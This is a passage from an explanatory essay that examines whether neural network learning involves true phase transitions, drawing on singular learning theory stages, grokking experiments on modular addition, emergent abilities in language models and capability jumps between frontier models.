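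| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Best guess without using the context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse results on unusually large inputs; many weights fall to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse of weights spreads |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

The loss falls in every stage, but only slightly in the regression model's last three. Those three take up 92 per cent of the training steps and account for less than 6 per cent of the improvement, so their boundaries are hard to see from the loss curve alone. The best argument for tracking λ̂ is that it picked out these changes, which independent measurements then confirmed. Runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages.

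It is much less clear whether the stages are phase transitions. The induction circuit forms over LM3 and LM4, which last 10,500 steps in total, a fifth of the run. The heads that will form it start to work together in LM2, before their outputs or attention patterns visibly change.

LM3, LR3 and LR4 pose a harder problem, because the estimated λ falls along with the loss. In the two-term formula, a solution with both lower loss and lower λ is preferable at every n, so no amount of data could make the two solutions swap rank. Chen and colleagues state the same condition, with the constant term included. Either the neglected terms matter a great deal in these three stages, or the stages have no Bayesian antecedent. Hoogland and colleagues regard the decreases in λ as an open problem, and theories of saddle-to-saddle training do not explain them either.

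### Looking at single components

Researchers can also estimate the coefficient for one attention head by letting only that head's weights vary. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the same kind of two-layer language model. The heads' coefficient curves started out alike and gradually diverged, and a clustering algorithm given only these curves grouped the heads by function. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with lower values than heads that memorise many phrases.

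The method can also distinguish heads that have the same function. Two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on general text, but one scored higher on computer code. Removing that head most impaired predictions of repeated patterns of punctuation and symbols. The two heads also acquired in-context learning at different times, which suggests that the whole model's jump combines several smaller developments.

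Wang and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the estimator. The theory defines λ at a minimum of the loss, and a network partway through training is probably not at one. Nobody knows the true value for a transformer, so they trust the ranking of the estimates more than their exact values.

Ji and colleagues independently tested the method on Pythia-1B, an openly released language model with a billion parameters. They first used interventions to identify 26 components that help the model close nested brackets, a skill it acquires gradually, and then measured the geometry around all 144 components at 154 snapshots. They found that the usual sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions, so it no longer samples the neighbourhood of the trained network.

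With smaller steps, changes in the curvature of the loss around a component tracked changes in its importance, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was still 0.50 when each component's curvature was compared with the typical importance across the model, so most of the signal is a shared trend. A measure closer to λ, which counts the constrained directions, was more specific to each component. Its correlation with importance was 0.47 in components outside the circuit but only 0.09 within it. The circuit's components grew stronger along directions that the data already constrained, which does not change the count. This seriously limits the use of λ̂ for observing circuits as they form.

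### Timaeus revises its premise

Timaeus revised the founding premise within months. It reported in its first progress update, in early 2024, that the toy model had transitions of the kind Watanabe's theory defines. The changes in the transformers were consistent with Bayesian transitions but "not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps", the small updates of ordinary training, so Timaeus adopted the term "developmental stages". It had never held that all structure forms in transitions, and it now expected enough of the important structure to form in discrete stages for the programme to be viable.

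In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that the sampling methods now worked on models with billions of parameters, and announced a finer tool, the *susceptibility*. In physics, the susceptibility of a magnet is the change in its magnetisation per unit of a weak outside field. It can be calculated from the magnet's own fluctuations, without applying any field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, replace the field with a slight shift in the training data, for example towards legal text, and the magnetisation with φ, the extra loss from varying one component's weights. The response is then

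χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ΔL is the difference between the loss on the new data and on the old, and Cov is the covariance over weights sampled near the trained network. No retraining is needed. In the 3-million-parameter model, one shared pattern explained 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer's responses and 99 per cent in the second's. The small remainder still helped to separate induction heads from heads that memorise phrases.

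*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the method to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and finds 510 clusters of text to which the components respond in similar ways. Replacing the posterior with a plain bell curve around the trained weights reduced the number to 288, so the shape of the loss contributes information. *Patterning* (2026) addresses the inverse problem, using susceptibilities to work out which changes in the data would produce a desired internal structure.

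Susceptibility is a more literal use of physics than the talk of transitions, but these studies use it to map structure in trained networks, not to look for transitions. A susceptibility that grew without limit as the system became larger would be evidence of a second-order transition.

### Objections to the programme

The practical reason to watch for transitions is that an observer can extrapolate a network's slow changes between them, but not the transitions. The slow stages in transformers weaken this argument, since a change that takes a fifth of the training run leaves time to react. A detector might also go off constantly without showing which changes matter. Supporters of the programme expect the largest transitions to be the easiest to find, but nobody knows how many small ones there are or whether they matter more for safety than the large ones.

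A more serious objection is that exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable for large networks, so the theory describes a learner that nobody can build. The reply is that the geometry of the loss shapes both the posterior and the path of training. Chen and colleagues' plateaus support this, but the missing hexagon shows how far the posterior and the training path can diverge. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the theory to learning from rewards, still describes the link to ordinary training as conjectural. The theory also applies to any singular model and does not explain what is special about transformers.

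Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, doubts the theory's significance, especially as an explanation of why networks do well on new inputs. When data are scarce, the outcome depends on which functions an architecture makes easy to represent, and λ alone does not explain why those functions should suit real problems. Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam agreed that the theory does not yet cover what most people want explained. He added that Skalse's preferred explanation also concerns singular models, and that researchers could study how it relates to λ. Even if Skalse is right about generalisation, the free energy formula could still describe transitions correctly.

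*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* challenges the two-term formula, which is exact only as n goes to infinity. For a network with many weights, the error at realistic n could be enormous, perhaps exponential in the number of weights. In the toy model, which has only 18 weights, a neglected constant moved the threshold by a third. Ji and colleagues found similar evidence in Pythia-1B. As they made their probe more sensitive, which corresponds to adding data, the number of constrained directions kept rising instead of settling at a fixed λ. If that holds for whole networks, the complexity penalty grows faster than λ log n over the range that matters, and the formula would put the transitions in the wrong place.

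## Grokking and abilities that appear with scale

Grokking is better suited to a finite-size test than most jumps in learning, because researchers can train thousands of small networks on the usual task and make it larger without turning it into a different kind of task.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. A dial with p numbers gives p² possible sums, or 9,409 when p = 97. The networks were trained on some of the possible sums and tested on the rest. They soon got nearly every training sum right but failed on most of the others. Much later, their accuracy on the unseen sums rose abruptly to almost 100 per cent.

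Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how such a network computes its answers. It represents each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and scores a candidate answer z for the sum x + y with terms of the form

cos(2πk(x + y − z)/p)

where k is a whole number, the frequency. Each term has its maximum of 1 at the right answer, and totals above p wrap round automatically. A single frequency is not enough in practice. With k = 1 and p = 97, the number next to the right answer already scores 0.998. Adding several frequencies separates them, because hardly any wrong answer does well on all of them.

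Nanda and colleagues measured the circuit separately from the memorised answers by keeping only these frequencies in the output. The circuit grew gradually while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor. Accuracy rose once *weight decay*, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, had removed most of the memorisation that masked the circuit. As with induction heads, a smooth process underlies the sudden improvement during training. This leaves open whether the network's final state changes sharply with the amount of training data.

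### Droplets, glass and traps

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derive a first-order transition for wide networks trained with added noise until they reach equilibrium. Their order parameter Φ measures how far a single neuron has specialised in the pattern it needs to learn. For modular addition, the probability of Φ has the form e^(−p·S(Φ)), where S does not grow with p, so p corresponds to the number of atoms in the magnet.

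The penalty for specialising grows as the square of a neuron's weights, while the benefit grows as their fourth power. The penalty therefore exceeds the benefit when a neuron specialises only a little, and the useful state forms as a separate minimum away from zero. This state becomes competitive with the one at zero when the noise is low enough or there is enough data.

The change then proceeds like vapour condensing in a closed vessel. Each droplet lowers the pressure and makes the next droplet less favourable, so vapour and liquid coexist over a range of volumes. In the network, the first neurons to specialise reduce the error, which makes specialising less favourable for the rest. In the calculation for p = 401, this mixed phase lies between noise levels of 0.227 and 0.175, and the error falls by about 30 per cent within it. Rubin and colleagues also trained ensembles of 200 networks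 at several sizes on a second task, learning a cubic polynomial, and saw the change sharpen as the size increased.

The calculation's weakness is that, for modular addition, its training set contains every possible sum, leaving no unseen sums to test generalisation. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation "washes out the generalization phenomena associated with Grokking", though they show in an appendix that a gap between training and test performance appears with finite data. They have derived a first-order transition in what the neurons represent, which is not quite the same as a transition from memorising to generalising.

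Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for the barrier that should separate two such states and found none. They used a one-layer transformer with p = 67 and half the sums in its training set, and estimated the volume of weight space for each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Their sampler records the combinations it has visited and moves away from them, so it eventually reaches even very rare ones. At low training loss, generalising networks occupied far more volume than memorising ones, and the volume did not dip between the two.

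Zhang and colleagues compare the memorising network to a glass, which forms when a liquid cools so fast that its molecules stall before they can arrange themselves. Similarly, training lowers the loss quickly but leaves the network in a poor arrangement, and then takes a long time to reach the more numerous solutions that generalise. When they held the overall size of the weights fixed, most of the delay disappeared and the network stayed close to the most numerous solutions throughout. They also built an optimiser from their sampler, and it generalised after about 2,000 steps with almost no delay. The weights grew large in that run, which counts against the idea that grokking is simply the shrinking of weights to a suitable size.

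However, their conclusion that grokking is not a first-order transition goes too far. They studied only one modulus, and at any finite size the equilibrium curve is continuous whether or not the transition is first-order. A map with only two coordinates can also miss a barrier along a third. They also kept the amount of data fixed and followed the equilibrium state as the training loss fell, whereas Rubin and colleagues' transition occurs as the data, noise or width varies. A network can relax slowly towards a state that became favourable when the amount of data crossed a sharp threshold.

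In a third account, grokking happens when noise carries the network over a barrier. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) deliberately trapped a linear network with 170 weights by starting it from a state that a stronger weight penalty had produced. The network found the best solution in about 10 epochs (passes through the data) from random weights, but took about 5,500 from the trap. As they lowered the learning rate, the logarithm of the escape time grew in proportion to the inverse of that rate, the same law that many chemical reactions follow.

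This clearly demonstrates hysteresis, which the earlier experiments with a digit classifier had not tested. It is less convincing as an explanation of ordinary grokking, because ordinary runs start from random weights, and the runs that started that way here had no delay. Grokking also occurs without sampling noise to push the network over a barrier. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the whole training set at every step, and all 30 of their networks reached 99 per cent accuracy on unseen sums between epochs 170 and 182.

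### A finite-size test on modular addition

Bi and colleagues tested whether the change sharpens as the system grows, as a phase transition should, without examining the mechanism. They measured size by the modulus p. Raising p enlarges the table of sums but keeps the rule and the network the same. The control parameter is f, the fraction of the table used for training.

For the order parameter, they feed unseen sums through the trained network and collect the internal vectors, each with 128 numbers. They then calculate how the variation among these vectors divides between independent directions, which is the *spectrum* of the representation. The order parameter is

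m = ln(variance in the top five directions / variance in all the others)

The score is 0 if the top five directions account for half the variance and about 2.2 if they account for 90 per cent. A network that has organised its representation around a few frequencies should score higher than one that has memorised separate answers.

The main sweep covers 6,500 networks, with 50 random seeds for each combination of 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions. A second sweep near the boundary adds 3,300 networks, covering six primes from 149 to 397 and eleven training fractions from 0.36 to 0.46. Bi and colleagues then apply four checks.

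1. They plot m against f for each p. The rise becomes steeper as p grows and stays in about the same place.
2. They calculate the Binder cumulant and find where the curves for different p cross. The crossings cluster near f = 0.390 in the main sweep and 0.418 in the closer one, and their spread narrows from 0.057 to 0.019. Neither set drifts significantly with size.
3. They take the peak variance of m across seeds at each p and fit two curves to it, a power law that keeps growing and a curve that levels off as in a crossover. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard score for comparing fits, favours the power law by 11.4 in the main sweep and 16.8 in the closer one. Statisticians usually regard a difference above 10 as strong evidence.
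4. They look for signs of the transition's order. The cumulant's lowest value, extrapolated to infinite p, is close to zero in the main sweep, which suggests a continuous transition. In the closer sweep it is −0.67, which suggests a first-order one. But a first-order transition should also split the seeds near the boundary into two groups, and the researchers find only one group. The order remains unresolved.

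This is the best evidence so far that grokking involves a phase transition in the strict sense. Similar checks on subtraction and multiplication gave the same result, with boundaries at somewhat different fractions.

But the sizes span only a factor of 7.5, from 53 to 397, and Bi and colleagues could not extract stable exponents from that range. Their estimates of one exponent varied from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes they compared. The third check also depends on the alternative they chose, a levelling curve proportional to 1 − e^(−bp). If each fit uses one peak per prime, an AIC difference of 16.8 over six primes means that this curve's squared error was about 16 times as large. But the curve can only flatten as p grows, so it would also fit poorly if the peak grew faster and faster up to p = 397 and levelled off later.

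The fluctuations in the test are differences between random seeds, not changes over time in one system at equilibrium. All 50 seeds at a given p and f share the same division of the table into training and test sums, so an unusual division would shift all their results together. Opus and Lu (2026) had this problem in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, with p = 113. None of their 16 networks grokked when trained on 25 per cent of the sums, 11 did with 30 per cent and all 16 did with 40 per cent. Each fraction used a different division of the table, so they do not attribute the trend to the amount of data.

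Training time may also matter. Five of Opus and Lu's networks at 30 per cent had not grokked by the 40,000-epoch limit, and some might have done so later. Bi and colleagues cap their runs at 40,000 steps of 512 examples. Near the boundary, that allows over 10,000 passes through the training data at p = 53 but only about 325 at p = 397. If networks on the larger problems had not finished learning when training stopped, part of the measured boundary may separate fast learning from slow learning.

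The network's width stays at 128 throughout. As p goes to infinity, the task must eventually become too large for the network, so a proper limit would have to increase the network's width along with p, just as the perceptron calculation increases weights and examples together. In Rubin and colleagues' limit, the width grows as the fourth power of p. Over Bi and colleagues' range of primes, the network would have to be about 3,000 times as wide at the largest prime as at the smallest.

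*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) compares six transformers with widths from 24 to 128, at moduli p = 47 and p = 59. It tracks an exponent D for how the size of the largest gradient bursts grows with the number of weights. For both moduli, D crosses 1 at about the moment of grokking, and runs that will grok differ from those that will not 100 to 200 epochs beforehand. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) had already reported such a crossing across eight system sizes, but with D rising through 1 instead of falling as it does in the transformers. This difference makes D hard to interpret as a measure of one kind of order. Both analyses also follow training time, not the amount of data.

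Chen and colleagues borrow the most from physics. They estimate five critical exponents, the powers that describe how quantities change near a second-order transition, both by fitting curves to measurements from many runs and by *renormalisation*. The two methods agree to within 10 per cent. In renormalisation, a physicist repeatedly merges neighbouring parts of a system and tracks how the interactions change. Neurons have no natural neighbours, so the researchers arrange them in a line with strongly interacting ones close together. But the closest pairs interact only about twice as strongly as the most distant, so the line captures little of the structure. Training time again takes the place of temperature, and the fluctuations peak at epoch 118, well before the supposed critical point at epoch 145. The agreement between the methods is interesting, but it is weaker evidence than Bi and colleagues'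 crossings.

### Abilities that appear as models grow

Researchers can vary the data and the size of the problem separately in modular addition, but this is much harder with the abilities of large language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the typical pattern as near-random performance up to some threshold of scale, then a sharp rise.

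Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability q, independently of the others. It gets a whole ten-token answer right with probability q¹⁰. If q rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the exact-match score rises from 11 to 60 per cent, although the model has improved only moderately on each token.

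Longer answers make the curve steeper, but this doesn't satisfy the finite-size test because the steep part also moves. The score reaches one half at q = 0.933 for ten tokens and at q = 0.993 for a hundred. Curves for different lengths never cross between q = 0 and q = 1, since a longer answer is always less likely to be fully right. In the limit of infinite length, the score is zero for every q below 1, so the only discontinuity is at q = 1, with no second phase beyond it.

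Even with better scoring, a plot of ability against model size uses size as the control parameter. A phase transition would require some other quantity to go to infinity, and a language benchmark has no obvious counterpart to p. Researchers still use the term freely. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports "phase transitions" from a comparison of two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, but two points are too few to show that a change is abrupt. The number of directions needed to describe the models' internal states during legal reasoning falls from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger, while for science and mathematics it barely changes.

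The scoring objection does not explain every jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40, using hundreds of random seeds. The smallest networks all failed. Once a network had enough layers or attention heads, some seeds succeeded and others failed, and few scored in between. The share of successes and the average accuracy then grew gradually with size, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success. A researcher who trains one network per size will usually get a result close to the most common one, and so see a jump.

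The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous score, the largest loss on any token of the answer. They also reset the last layers of a language model with 500 million parameters and retrained it 80 times on a mixture with 10 per cent multiple-choice questions. The runs split in a similar way, with one group scoring near zero and the other at or above 25 per cent, the level of guessing. Much of the difference was therefore whether the model had learned to give a valid answer. A model three times as large showed no split on the same mixture.

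Two groups of outcomes under the same conditions resemble coexistence at a first-order transition. Bi and colleagues looked for such groups in grokking but did not find them. However, each seed produces a separate network, which need not move between the two states as a physical system can. To make the comparison literal, someone would have to show that the range of model sizes with mixed outcomes shrinks to a point as the task is enlarged.

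Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, connect jumps across model sizes with jumps during training. They examined Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size, on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the right token stayed low and then rose sharply between two training snapshots, usually 1,000 steps apart. The timing of this rise varied widely between seeds, and some small models never showed it, but it came earlier on average in larger models. A plot of final performance against size can therefore show a jump at the size where the rise starts to happen before training ends. Longer training could move that jump to smaller models, so the jump doesn't necessarily show the minimum size needed for the ability.

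The researchers also copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the snapshot after the jump into the one before, which recovered most of the improvement. In a separate puzzle, each output depended on 3 of 16 input bits, and the loss fell in steps as the network found the right bits for one output after another. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the attention towards the right positions, the network learned smoothly and almost immediately. Most of the delay came from finding which positions to attend to, so a phase transition isn't needed to explain it.

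### Jumps between frontier models

The most capable models are released separately, often months apart, so the public sees even a smooth trend in steps. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluation group METR (2026) tracks the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR finds that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On that trend, a model released six months after its predecessor would have about 3.2 times the horizon.

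The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in its ability to exploit software flaws. Losing seven months of preparation is serious for anyone defending software, whatever the cause. But the gain is poor evidence of a phase transition, because the trend plots ability against release date, which is not a control parameter. Successive models can differ in size, data and training method at the same time. If a developer made an unusually large investment in one model, that model could be ahead of the trend even though ability rose smoothly with each of those ingredients. To find out whether the ability changes abruptly, researchers would need a series of models between the old one and the new one that differ in a single ingredient. They would then need a separate measure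 of size, to see whether the change sharpens as size increases.
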